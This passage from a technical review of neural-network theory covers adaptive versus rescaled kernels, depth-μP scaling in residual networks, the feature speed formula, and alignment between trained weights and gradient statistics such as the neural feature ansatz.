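Fischer and colleagues compared their equations with networks sampled by Langevin training. One task was XOR, in which no linear rule can separate the classes. They measured how closely the output kernel aligned with the targets, using a score that ignores the kernel's overall size. Alignment was higher than for the infinite-width kernel and increased with more data, fewer units and smaller weight variance, as predicted. A test on handwritten digits gave similar agreement.

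The equations allow any ratio of P to N, but the researchers solved them for nonlinear networks only to first order in C̃, which requires P to be much smaller than N. The XOR experiments used 12 training inputs and mostly 500 units per layer. Predictions became less accurate for narrower networks and larger training sets.

At this order, a layer's feature kernel changes by C̃ times the kernel's variance across random initializations. This variance disturbs predictions in the 2023 theory, but here it is what allows the data to change the kernel. One might therefore expect the most feature learning on the critical line, where kernel fluctuations and backward signals reach furthest through the layers.

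In networks of depth 20, feature learning was instead strongest at a weight variance well below the critical value. Lowering the variance weakens transmission between layers but increases the mismatch at the output, and the product of these two factors is largest at an intermediate variance. Below that variance, feature learning dropped suddenly as gradients vanished. Shrinking only the output weights increased the mismatch without weakening transmission, and strengthened feature learning in every layer.

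### Adaptive kernel predictors and weight decay

In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) returned to infinite width with P and γ₀ fixed. They described two cases in which a trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression with its own learned kernel.

One is Langevin training that has reached the posterior. The predictor then uses only the top layer's feature kernel:

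f(x) = Φᴸ(x, X)[Φᴸ(X, X) + τ_L I]⁻¹y,

where τ_L depends on the noise level and the strength of the weight decay. The researchers call Φᴸ the adaptive neural Bayesian kernel. Conjugate kernels determine its value, and G does not enter the formula.

The other is the case that Bordelon and Pehlevan had found in 2022: gradient descent with weight decay but no noise, where the kernel is the final NTK. Here the backward kernel enters the prediction directly. Weight decay of strength λ adds a term to the equation for the output:

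df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x′)Δ(x′) − λκf(x),

where κ is again the power by which the output grows with the weights. When training stops changing the output, the two terms balance, so f(x) = Σ K(x, x′)Δ(x′)/(λκ) for every input, including new ones. Without weight decay, the balance requires only that the training errors be zero, which says nothing about new inputs. The random initial weights then keep influencing the predictions, whereas weight decay erases their contribution at the rate e^(−λt).

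Lauditi and colleagues confirmed the difference in a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. Regression with the final NTK reproduced the network's test predictions only when the network was trained with weight decay.

For linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, prior weights of variance 1, a target vector of length 1 and no noise, the strength of the feature kernel along the target in layer l of the Bayesian solution is

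c_l = (1 + γ₀²/c_L)ˡ.

With one hidden layer and γ₀ = 1, this gives 1.62, compared with 1.41 at the end of ordinary gradient descent. With three hidden layers, the strengths are 1.38, 1.91 and 2.63, so the target's influence on the features grows by a constant factor with each layer toward the output.

On CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, both adaptive kernels had lower test loss than the fixed infinite-width kernel when training data were plentiful. With few examples, the fixed kernel could do better because the adaptive ones overfitted. The test in a ReLU network of depth five was weaker because the researchers started their solver from the trained network's own kernels, with some noise added. The solver returned to those kernels, which shows that they solve the equations, but not that the solver could have found them without starting nearby.

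### Does one rescaling factor explain most of this?

Equations for full kernels require P × P matrices for every layer. A simpler approach keeps the infinite-width kernel and changes only its overall scale. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) call these two approaches kernel adaptation and kernel scaling in *Lecture notes*, and explain how they are connected.

The strongest case for scaling comes from Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*. They replace the infinite-width output kernel K with QK, where Q = q₁q₂⋯q_L contains one factor per layer. In a random linear network, these are the same independent factors with variance 2/N that made the kernels noisy in the earlier example. Baglioni and colleagues assume that nonlinear networks behave in approximately the same way. The posterior then selects the factors that minimize

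Σ (q_l − log q_l) + (1/N)[log det(τI + QK) + yᵀ(τI + QK)⁻¹y].

The sum over layers keeps each factor near 1, while the bracket adjusts the kernel to the size of the targets. For one hidden layer with P = N and no noise, the solution is Q = √s, where s = yᵀK⁻¹y/P compares the targets with the typical outputs of a random network. If s is 0.25, Q is 0.5 and the kernel shrinks by half.

Baglioni and colleagues tested the predictions on digits, CIFAR-10 images and random data. They mostly used 200 units per layer, with up to about ten hidden layers and up to 2.5 training examples per unit. The rescaled kernel accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference in training and test loss between finite networks and the infinite-width theory. They argue that more complex theories should be compared against this kernel, since a large improvement over the infinite-width limit may come only from a change of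 scale.

If finite width only multiplies the kernel K by a single factor Q, it cannot change the average prediction when there is no noise, because Q cancels in QK(x, X)[QK(X, X)]⁻¹y. Q changes only how much predictions vary between samples from the posterior. In a ReLU network with four hidden layers, trained on cars and planes, the advantage of γ₀ = 1 over the standard output scale came almost entirely from lower variance.

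### The case for fully adaptive kernels

The rescaled kernel describes a network's outputs but not its hidden layers. In the same four-layer network, the measured feature kernel of the top hidden layer had clear blocks for the two classes, while the rescaled kernel had none and still predicted the test error well. The results on XOR are consistent with this, because the kernels can change shape without changing the predictions much. In deep linear networks, a new component along the targets in each layer's kernel has exactly the same effect on the outputs as rescaling. In Bhandarkar and Hanin's calculation, the learned kernel similarly multiplied all predictions by a common factor. Finding out which features a network has learned still requires the adaptive equations.

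Researchers disagree about whether adaptation also improves the average prediction. Lauditi and colleagues report, from both theory and experiment, that the fixed kernel describes predictions poorly when γ₀ is held constant. But they compared their kernels with fixed kernels at their original scale. Whenever regression includes a penalty, rescaling the kernel changes the average prediction too, so their comparison does not show how much of the gain requires changing the kernel's shape. Baglioni and colleagues accept that the average predictions may differ more on other tasks.

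Their own experiments include cases in which one factor is not enough. In convolutional networks, a matrix of factors reweights pairs of image positions, and finite width noticeably shifts the average predictions for individual images. In fully connected ReLU networks with at least six hidden layers and 2.5 training examples per unit, sampling at low noise first reached a plateau that matched the rescaled kernel's prediction. After up to millions of updates, the training and test losses suddenly dropped below that prediction. The drop occurred with several sampling algorithms and was more pronounced in larger networks. In these cases, the rescaled kernel therefore describes a long-lived intermediate state, not the final one.

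Another example is sparse parity, in which the target is the product of a few binary inputs among many irrelevant ones. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units showed almost no alignment with the target until the training set reached a critical size, and then aligned abruptly. Regression with the infinite-width kernel improved only gradually. Multiplying that kernel by a constant would not help it identify the relevant inputs, because it would still treat all inputs alike.

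A theory in which each unit responds to the average behavior of the others predicted roughly when the alignment began, but underestimated the improvement that followed. In the trained networks, units that happened to align slightly better with the target received larger updates, so a few specialized while most stayed near their initial state. Göring and colleagues therefore gave each input coordinate its own adjustable weight variance, and the theory matched the measured test errors across training-set sizes and noise levels.

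## Depth and residual connections, 2017 to 2026

In the networks described so far, each layer replaces the signal from the layer below. When these plain networks are very deep, the gradients for different inputs become less alike toward the lower layers, and their size varies widely between initializations, even on the critical line, where χ₁ = 1. Most very deep networks in use avoid these problems with residual connections, also called skip connections, which change the backward recursion and have reopened the question of when backward weights can be treated as independent of forward weights.

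### From a product to a sum

With a skip connection, each layer adds something to the pre-activations instead of replacing them:

hˡ⁺¹ = hˡ + βWˡφ(hˡ)/√N.

The added part is called the branch, and the constant β sets its size. The gradient also has two routes back, one along the skip connection and one through the branch:

gˡ = gˡ⁺¹ + βφ′(hˡ)·zˡ,  with zˡ = (Wˡ)ᵀgˡ⁺¹/√N as before.

Under gradient independence, the signs of z are unrelated to gˡ⁺¹, so the product of the two parts averages to zero. With weights of variance 1, this leaves

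Gˡ(x, x′) = Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′) + β²Φ̇ˡ(x, x′)Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′).

In a plain network, only the product Φ̇G would remain. Here it is an addition to what arrives from above, and the backward kernel is a sum over the layers above:

Gˡ = Gᴸ + β² Σ Φ̇ᵏGᵏ⁺¹,  k = l, …, L − 1.

The skip connection therefore prevents gradients from vanishing, but they can still explode. For ReLU, Φ̇(x, x) is ½. With β = 1, the squared gradient grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, or about 600 million over 50 layers. With β = 1/√L, the factor is 1 + 1/(2L), and the product over L layers approaches √e ≈ 1.65 as L grows. A much smaller β, such as 1/L, also keeps G finite, but the initial random weights then have no effect on G in the limit.

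With unscaled branches, the rate of gradient growth depends on the activation function. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang, 2017) found that skip connections often make this growth slower than exponential, in many cases a power of depth. With tanh, the pre-activations grow as the branches accumulate, so more units saturate and each further layer adds less to the gradient. In MNIST experiments, the predicted gradient growth or the predicted distance between inputs accurately indicated which initializations would perform well on test data. The best weight variance depended on depth, so the standard choices for plain networks were not optimal.

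The order of operations within the branch also matters. If the activation function comes after the weights, a ReLU branch can only add nonnegative numbers. The L contributions of size 1/√L then add up to order √L, so the features grow with depth despite the scaling. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics*, proved this growth and observed it in trained networks. Applying the activation first, as in the equation above, avoids it.

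### Kernels at infinite depth

Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, derived the limit of infinite width and depth for β = 1/√L. Each layer changes the signal only slightly, so a continuous variable τ = l/L, which runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, can replace the layer number. Let H(x, x′) be the inner product of two inputs' pre-activation vectors divided by the width. At initialization, the recursions become differential equations:

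∂H/∂τ = Φ,  ∂G/∂τ = −Φ̇G,  K = ∫₀¹ GΦ dτ,

where K is the hidden weights' part of the NTK. The squared error of the finite-depth kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/L².

In a residual ReLU network, these equations imply that infinite depth no longer erases the information about which inputs are similar. For example, suppose two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5 and pre-activations of variance 1, and the readout acts directly on the top pre-activations. The correlation between the pre-activations rises only to 0.55 at the top. The cosine between the two gradient vectors falls from 1 at the top to 0.85 at the bottom, whereas it fell to 0.35 in a plain ReLU network with just three hidden layers.

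During training, the pre-activation of a typical unit follows a random path through the layers, plus a learned part:

h(τ) = h(0) + ∫₀^τ du + γ₀ ∫₀^τ dτ′ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ C(τ′)g(τ′).

The increments du are Gaussian with covariance Φdτ, and the sum runs over the training inputs. The function C combines the error-weighted feature kernel with response functions for the shared weights. Bordelon and colleagues derived this limit for a fixed number of examples and training steps, using methods from physics without a formal proof. They worked out two special cases, lazy training and linear networks, because the general equations are too hard to solve in practice.

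### Depth-μP

In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) reached the same scaling by asking which combinations of branch size and learning rate have a useful limit. They multiplied each branch by L^(−a) and made each weight update proportional to L^(−c).

| Exponents | Behavior as depth grows |
|---|---|
| a < ½ | Activations explode at initialization |
| a + c < 1 | Training is unstable |
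| a + c > 1 | Training changes nothing |
| a + c = 1, ½ < a ≤ 1 | Features learn, but nearby layers become nearly identical |
| a + c = 1, a > 1 | Hidden activations explode during training |
| a = c = ½ | Features learn and nearby layers stay different |

The last choice, depth-μP, multiplies each of the L residual branches by 1/√L. At initialization, each branch contributes an independent random vector of size 1/√L, and these sum to order one. A training step changes each branch's contribution by about 1/L, but the changes point in related directions, so they also sum to order one. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate doesn't depend on depth, because the branch factor already shrinks the gradient by 1/√L. Adam normalizes the size of gradients, which removes this shrinkage, so its learning rate must be proportional to 1/√L.

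Yang and colleagues call the difference between nearby layers feature diversity. Under depth-μP, the features follow a jagged random path and change by about √ε over a small fraction ε of the layers. With smaller residual branches, the path is smooth and the change is about ε, so the features change by about 1% over 1% of the layers, instead of about 10%. Among activation functions that scale in proportion to their input, such as ReLU, the absolute value gives the greatest diversity, and it performed significantly better in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

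Scaling residual branches by 1/√L under μP lets one tune a shallow network and reuse its settings in a deep one. Bordelon and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data. Under μP alone, the best learning rate stayed the same across widths but changed with depth. Adding the 1/√L scaling kept it the same across both. Normalization layers without this scaling helped only partly. Momentum and γ₀ also transferred between depths, as did learning rates for vision transformers. Why the best settings agree even when the networks' losses differ remained an open question.

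### The feature speed formula

The argument for depth-μP estimates how fast features move. Chizat and Netrapalli (2023), in *The Feature Speed Formula*, found an exact expression for this speed that holds at any point in training. Let h be the vector of layer v, ℒ the loss, and b = ∂ℒ/∂h the backward vector, which for a single input is g multiplied by a number. The weights w_ℓ of layer ℓ have learning rate η_ℓ. In very small steps, only the weights up to layer v affect h, which therefore moves at the rate

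dh/dt = −Σ η_ℓ (∂h/∂w_ℓ)(∂ℒ/∂w_ℓ)ᵀ,  ℓ ≤ v.

Now take the inner product with −b. By the chain rule, bᵀ(∂h/∂w_ℓ) = ∂ℒ/∂w_ℓ, so

−bᵀ(dh/dt) = Σ η_ℓ ‖∂ℒ/∂w_ℓ‖².

The right-hand side is the rate at which the weights up to layer v reduce the loss. The left-hand side equals ‖b‖ × ‖dh/dt‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the feature update and −b. Dividing gives the formula:

‖dh/dt‖ = (loss decrease due to the weights up to layer v)/(‖b‖ cos θ).

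For a given decrease in the loss, features move further when the backward vector b is smaller. μP keeps features moving in wide networks because it divides the output by a further √N, which shrinks ‖b‖ by the same factor.

The angle depends on what Chizat and Netrapalli call the backward-to-feature kernel,

K_v = Σ η_ℓ (∂h/∂w_ℓ)(∂h/∂w_ℓ)ᵀ,  ℓ ≤ v,

which turns the backward vector into the feature update: dh/dt = −K_v b. Despite its name, it is a different object from the backward kernel G. For one input, K_v has an entry for each pair of *units* in the layer and depends only on the weights below, whereas G has an entry for each pair of *inputs*. At the output layer, K_v is the NTK.

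If b is Gaussian and independent of K_v, as in typical wide networks at initialization, cos θ approaches the mean eigenvalue of K_v divided by the square root of the mean squared eigenvalue. This ratio is 1 only if all the eigenvalues are equal. When they are uneven, the layers below stretch some directions much more than others, which is the failure of dynamical isometry that Pennington and colleagues studied in 2017.

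In plain ReLU networks, Chizat and Netrapalli proved that the cosine falls as 1/√ℓ with the layer number ℓ if all layers contribute equally to the loss decrease. Bhandarkar and Hanin's one-step result for plain linear networks implies a similar decline. Their cosine is ℓ/√dₗ, where dₗ is the strength of the new feature component. This gives 0.51 in layer 10 and 0.17 in layer 100. Features in deep plain networks therefore move far for a small improvement in the loss, mostly in directions that do not reduce it.

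In residual networks with branches of order 1/√L, the cosine stays of order one at any depth. Chizat and Netrapalli proved this for linear networks and observed it in ReLU networks of width 200. For a linear network with β = 1/√L and equal learning rates in the hidden layers, the cosine at the top is √(3/5), or about 0.77.

The formula covers only gradient descent, not optimizers such as Adam. It also covers only layers that the whole signal passes through, so it does not apply inside a residual block. The angle estimates assume a single input.

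### Do independent backward weights become exact at infinite depth?

In December 2025, Yao and colleagues argued that depth-μP removes the need to track shared weights. They gave a proof that gradient independence holds throughout training in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, even though features change.

At initialization, they split the backward signal into two parts. The forward pass has already fixed what Wˡ does to one vector, φ(hˡ), and nothing else about the matrix. Conditional on the forward pass, the pre-gradient is therefore

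zˡ = c φ(hˡ) + independent noise,  c = aᵀgˡ⁺¹/‖φ(hˡ)‖²,

where a = Wˡφ(hˡ)/√N is the forward signal. The vectors a and gˡ⁺¹ are nearly unrelated, so their inner product is of order √N, while the denominator is of order N. The coefficient c is then about 1/√N, and the mean squared error of assuming independence is of order 1/N. Under depth-μP, this bound holds at every depth. In a plain ReLU network, by comparison, the variance of G grows exponentially with L/N.

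After one training step, a shared-weight term survives even at infinite width. Let Δ be the error and η the learning rate. According to Yao and colleagues, layer l receives two contributions along its own gradient:

- the learned change in its weights adds (1/L)ηΔΦˡ⁻¹gˡ;
- the reuse of its initial weights adds (1/L²)ηΔΦˡ⁻²Φ̇ˡ⁻¹gˡ.

Over L layers, the learned changes add up to order one, but the shared-weight terms add up to only 1/L. Yao and colleagues therefore drop the latter and obtain a limit that they call neural feature dynamics. For training step k, with one example per step, it reads

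dh_k = Σ ηΔᵢΦᵢₖ gᵢ dτ + du_k,

dg_k = Σ ηΔᵢGᵢₖ φ(hᵢ)φ′(h_k) dτ + φ′(h_k) dr_k,

where i runs over the earlier steps and dg is the change in g for a small step *down* the network. In words, a unit's pre-activation collects past gradients weighted by the feature kernel on its way up, and its gradient collects past activations weighted by the backward kernel on its way down. Both also take random steps, du and dr, with covariances Φdτ and Gdτ. These random steps are independent of each other, and the equations contain no response functions.

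#### A conflict with the earlier limit

Yang and colleagues' 2023 equations for linear residual networks keep the shared-weight term at infinite depth, at the same order as the learning term. The result differs from Yao and colleagues' because their term includes only the update of the layer immediately below, whereas skip connections carry the updates of *all* lower layers to layer l. Each of those updates moved the features along a gradient that had already passed down through Wˡ, so each contributes a shared-weight term of order 1/L². There are up to L of these terms, so their total for each layer is of order 1/L. Bordelon and Pehlevan likewise found in 2025 that linear residual networks require response functions between different layers, because the skip connections make the layers statistically dependent.

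The first training step offers a simple test, though neither paper makes this comparison. Take a linear network in which only the hidden weights learn, with one input of variance 1. A small step must change the output in proportion to the NTK, K = ∫GΦdτ. Here Φ = e^τ and G = e^(1−τ), so K = e ≈ 2.72. If the backward pass uses an independent copy of the weights, the mixed kernel G̃ from the study of other learning rules replaces G. The skip connections carry the readout vector down unchanged in both the true and the substitute gradient, but the random parts of the two are unrelated. G̃ therefore equals 1 in every layer, and the output changes by only ∫e^τdτ = e − 1 ≈ 1.72. The same calculation works at finite depth:

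| Number of branches L | Output change, shared weights | Output change, independent backward weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 2.48 | 1.64 |
| Infinite | 2.72 | 1.72 |

The gap grows with depth and approaches 1, so shared weights account for 37% of the first change in the output of an infinitely deep network. Yao and colleagues' limiting equations give 1.72, which disagrees with the NTK. Gradient independence is therefore not exact at infinite depth, at least for linear networks. Under Depth-μP, however, the effect of sharing weights on the size of feature changes levels off at a factor of about 2.3 in the squared change of the top features, whereas in plain linear networks it keeps growing with depth, without limit.

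#### The test on CIFAR-10

Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with training in which the backward pass used an independent copy of the forward weights. They trained three kinds of network with 128 units per layer on CIFAR-10, at increasing depths.

| Architecture | Effect of greater depth | Shared and independent backward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Gradients vanish and little is learned | Loss curves stay apart |
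| Residual network, μP only | Training becomes unstable or overfits | Loss curves stay apart |
| Residual network, depth-μP | Training and test loss improve | Loss curves move closer together |

At width 256 the first two architectures were more stable, but their curves still did not match, while the agreement under depth-μP improved.

The theory of feedback alignment would predict the result for plain networks, since an independent backward copy makes G̃ start at zero in all but the top hidden layer. Skip connections keep G̃ at 1, so the hidden layers receive a useful signal from the first step. The close agreement under depth-μP supports gradient independence as a good approximation in these networks, but it does not show that the two methods share a limit. For an infinitely deep ReLU network with all weights trained, the one-input calculation gives an initial learning speed only 20% lower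 with independent backward weights, and loss curves on a real dataset could easily look similar despite that difference.

The theory also covers only blocks with a single weight matrix, gradient descent on one example at a time, and a number of training steps that stays fixed as the network grows. The convergence theorem requires φ′ to change smoothly, which excludes ReLU. The theory does not cover transformers, the architecture of most language models, because their blocks contain several layers.

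### Blocks with more than one layer

Yang and colleagues found that depth-μP fails for blocks that first compute x = W₁h/√N and then add W₂φ(x)/√(LN) to h. The best learning rate shifted with depth, both in simple networks and in a transformer trained on web text. They concluded that no scaling of this family can fully fix the problem.

Yao and colleagues traced the failure to the inner layer. The gradient for W₁ passes through the branch and is multiplied by its factor of 1/√L, so training changes x by only about 1/√L. In a very deep network, the inner features hardly change, even though the blocks' combined output still does. They correct this by multiplying the learning rate of W₁ by √L. With the standard rule, the best rate on CIFAR-10 was about 0.5 at depth 3 but about 1 at depths 6 and 9. With the correction, it was 0.5 at all three depths, and a network of depth 64 reached lower training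 and test losses.

The correction may not work at every depth. Under the standard rule, the small changes from all the inner layers already add up to an effect of order one on the output. Multiplying the inner layers' learning rate by √L makes this initial effect grow like √L, so much deeper networks would probably need the rate lowered again.

Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, studied networks in which the width of h and the number of hidden units in each block can grow at different rates. The behavior depends on α, the width of h divided by the total number of hidden units in all blocks. If α tends to zero, the random contributions of the blocks average out and the features follow a smooth path through the layers. If α stays positive, the path keeps its random variation and the network still learns its inner features. In a typical transformer, each block has four times as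 many hidden units as h has entries, so α is 1/(4L) and tends to zero as the depth L grows. Chaintron and colleagues' error bound for two-layer blocks covers the smooth case.

Random variation between blocks disappears in the smooth limit, but weight sharing between the forward and backward passes remains essential within each block. For a linear example with branch strength β₀, Zhou and Bordelon's formula gives a squared feature change of 4(β₀ητ)² after one step as α tends to zero. The changes in W₁ and W₂ contribute equally to the feature change. The change in W₁ follows a gradient that came through W₂ᵀ, and the next forward pass multiplies it by W₂, so its contribution aligns with the gradient of h. If an independent copy replaced W₂ᵀ, this contribution would become random noise that averages out, leaving a quarter of the squared change.

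Strengthening the branches can restore the lost random variation, but it also amplifies each training step, so the learning rate must fall and the network gradually stops learning inner features. Zhou and Bordelon propose Half Copy, an alternative that keeps the usual network shape and starts groups of hidden units with identical incoming weights and partly correlated outgoing weights. For example, it compensates for doubling the hidden units by using groups of four with a correlation of ⅓. The correlated contributions cancel less, so the random variation survives, and training can still make the units different.

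They tested the recipes on CIFAR-10 and on a small collection of Shakespeare's plays. They estimate that keeping α fixed reached the same training loss as the smooth recipe with 20% fewer parameters, and that Half Copy did so with 40% fewer. In the largest Shakespeare comparison, between models of about 815 million parameters, the loss was 0.368 with fixed α and 0.392 with the smooth recipe. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the squared size of the blocks' random contributions at initialization was about 100 times that of the input's contribution, so a limit that averages them away would miss most of the initial signal.

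Networks close to an infinite-depth limit did not necessarily perform well. With Half Copy and a fixed number of parameters, a single very wide block gave the lowest training loss on the Shakespeare text, while GPT-2 did substantially better with 12 or 24 blocks than with one. Zhou and Bordelon note that there is still no theory of when to prefer depth to width.

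## What gradients leave in the weights of trained networks, 2022 to 2026

The infinite-width and infinite-depth theories start from a network's initial weights and predict how its kernels change. Since 2022, researchers have also worked backward from trained networks, looking for traces of the gradients in the final weights. If those traces follow a simple rule, researchers can use them to identify which features a network has learned without following its training.

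### Comparing inputs and comparing units

Write a layer's gradient vectors for P inputs as the rows of a matrix g, with P rows and N columns. The backward kernel G = ggᵀ/N has an entry for each pair of inputs. Multiplying the same matrices in the other order gives the gradient covariance S = gᵀg/P, which has an entry for each pair of units. An entry of S is large when the output depends on both units in similar ways across the inputs. (Despite its name, S does not subtract the average gradient.)

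Apart from the factors N and P, G and S have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If gᵀg multiplies a vector v by μ, then ggᵀ multiplies the vector gv by μ, because ggᵀ(gv) = g(gᵀgv) = μgv. The two-unit network from the start of this reference had gradients (1, −2) and (1, 0), which give a G with rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) and an S with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Both have eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38. The eigenvalues match only if G and S are computed from the same inputs.

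G suits infinite-width theories because its size does not grow with the layer's width. However, rotating all the gradient vectors together changes S but not G, so G alone does not determine how the gradients are oriented relative to the weights. Research on trained weights depends on this orientation, and so does the angle between feature updates and the backward pass in the feature speed formula.

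### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for every layer of a trained network. They called it an ansatz, a form that one assumes without having derived it. Let a be the vector of activations that enters a layer, and let W be the layer's weights, with any factor of 1/√N included. The ansatz relates two matrices:

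- the neural feature matrix, WᵀW;
- the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, which is the average of (∂f/∂a)(∂f/∂a)ᵀ over the training inputs.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so it measures how strongly the layer passes on that direction of its input. Replacing WᵀW with the AGOP gives the average squared slope of the network's output along v. According to the ansatz, the two matrices are proportional throughout training, so a layer amplifies each direction in proportion to its influence on the output.

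Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so the correlation reflects how training changed the weights. The correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998 for the first layer of networks trained on four tasks with photographs of faces.

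The AGOP can also show what a network relies on. A network trained to detect lipstick reached 90.8% accuracy, but both matrices highlighted the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then turned the ansatz into a learning method without backpropagation. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel regression, computes the AGOP of the fitted function, uses it to rescale the inputs, and repeats. It achieved the best results at the time on two collections of tabular tasks. They proved the ansatz only in special cases, such as training a single layer whose weights start at zero.

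### Why weights and gradients align

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, traced the correlation to a simple identity. Since h = Wa, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂a = Wᵀ ∂f/∂h. This is the pre-gradient z, up to scale, and averaging its outer product gives

AGOP = WᵀSW.

The ansatz therefore compares WᵀW with WᵀSW. The two are proportional if S is a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise, their similarity depends on how closely W's output directions match the main directions of S.

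To test this, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a target that sums the products of neighboring inputs among the first five. S was far from the identity, with eigenvalues whose standard deviation was 5.9 times their average. Even so, WᵀW and the AGOP had a cosine similarity of 0.93. When they kept the eigenvalues of S but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, the similarity fell to 0.53. The eigenvalues, which S shares with G, therefore do not explain the match on their own.

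The first moments of training show how the alignment arises. Let the rows of X be the layer's inputs and let D be the diagonal matrix of errors. After a short time t, gradient descent has changed the weights by W̄ = t gᵀDX, up to a constant. Multiplying out gives

W̄ᵀW̄ ∝ XᵀD G DX,  W̄ᵀSW̄ ∝ XᵀD G² DX.

The learned parts of the two matrices differ only in the power to which the backward kernel is raised. They are proportional if all the nonzero eigenvalues of G are equal, and usually similar if not. In the earlier example of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two orthogonal inputs, G is 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, and the cosine similarity between the learned parts is 0.98 whether the targets are equal or opposite.

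Beaglehole and colleagues proved that this initial similarity tends to 1 for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and the target has a linear part. In that setting, the largest part of G is the same for every pair of inputs. But the result depends on the data. For networks with squared activations, they constructed datasets that lowered the initial similarity by amounts close to those their theory predicted.

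Later in training, the similarity was consistently higher for the learned part of the weights than for the full weights, in fully connected and convolutional layers and in the attention layers of a small language model. The random initial weights lower the similarity for the full weights until the learned part outgrows them. With large initial weights, WᵀW can remain close to the identity and the ansatz fails.

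The researchers also tried to strengthen the alignment directly. Their update rule gives each layer a fixed step length regardless of gradient size, long in the first layer and very short in the layers above. On the products task, the similarity rose to nearly 1 for all initial weight sizes, and the learned features matched those of the target more closely.

### Six alignments among activations, weights and gradients

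In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose a broader rule, the canonical representation hypothesis. It adds activations to the comparison and considers both sides of a weight matrix. It also uses gradients of the loss rather than of the output, so inputs with larger errors count for more.

| Side of W | Signal | Gradient | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
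| Input | covariance of a | covariance of the loss gradient for a | WᵀW |
| Output | covariance of h | covariance of the loss gradient for h | WWᵀ |

The hypothesis is that the three matrices in each row are proportional to one another after training. Each of the two rows contains three pairs, so there are six alignments. The alignment between gradients and weights on the input side is the neural feature ansatz with loss gradients.

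The proposed cause is a balance between noise and weight decay. Let e be minus the loss gradient for h, η the learning rate and γ the strength of weight decay. A training step on one input changes h by η(|a|²e − γh). If |a|² is about the same for all inputs and the covariance of h has stopped changing, then

|a|²⟨ehᵀ + heᵀ⟩ − 2γ⟨hhᵀ⟩ + η|a|⁴⟨eeᵀ⟩ = 0,

where the angle brackets denote averages over inputs. The first term describes learning, the second the contraction from weight decay, and the third the expansion from noisy updates. If the average weight update is also zero, then ⟨eaᵀ⟩ = γW, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives ⟨ehᵀ⟩ = γWWᵀ. The covariance of h is then a weighted sum of WWᵀ and the gradient covariance.

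Full proportionality also requires the average change in WWᵀ to be zero. Together, the two conditions on the weights imply that the updates do not vary, but training on small batches usually keeps them varying. Ziyin and colleagues name this conflict as a main reason why the alignments break, so real layers can only approximate the case described in the proof.

In the last layers of an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, all six correlations exceeded 0.7 early in training and then rose further. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the alignment, and layers nearer the output aligned better. Alignment was weaker in convolutional layers. In a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, each attention head's final activations aligned more closely with its gradients than with the activations of other heads or with its own initial activations.

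#### When the alignments break

If only some alignments hold, the others can become power laws. For example, if the covariance of a is proportional to WᵀW, then, since h = Wa, the covariance of h is proportional to W(WᵀW)Wᵀ = (WWᵀ)², the square of the output-side matrix WWᵀ. Ziyin and colleagues proved that one alignment on each side is enough to produce such relations among all the matrices, within suitable subspaces.

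In the transformer, the eigenvalues of the activation covariance scaled as a power of the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance, with an exponent of roughly 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second, and 1 in the layers above. Nearly all the positive exponents measured lay between 1/3 and 3, the range the theory predicts.

The full hypothesis also requires the covariance of h to be proportional to WWᵀ. By the same calculation, WWᵀ must then be proportional to its own square, so all its nonzero eigenvalues are equal. The layer therefore discards some directions and only rotates and uniformly rescales the rest. Ziyin and colleagues proved that, for a classifier that fits its training set perfectly and whose loss gradients vary equally in all output directions, the full hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse, in which all members of a class have the same activations in the last hidden layer.

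They also objected to the original ansatz. Multiplying a network's second output by 10 and dividing it by 10 again inside the loss leaves the hidden weights and their training unchanged, but makes that output count 100 times as much in the AGOP. In general, WᵀW cannot be proportional to the AGOP both before and after this change. Using loss gradients avoids the problem because the two factors cancel, and single-output networks do not have it.

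### A relation that must hold when training stops

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, asked what one can prove about WᵀW without guessing. If training with weight decay λ has reached a point where the loss gradient for W is zero, then

λW + (1/P) Σ (∂ℓ/∂h)aᵀ = 0,

where ℓ is the loss on one input and the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ gives

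WᵀW = −(1/(Pλ)) Σ (∂ℓ/∂a)aᵀ.

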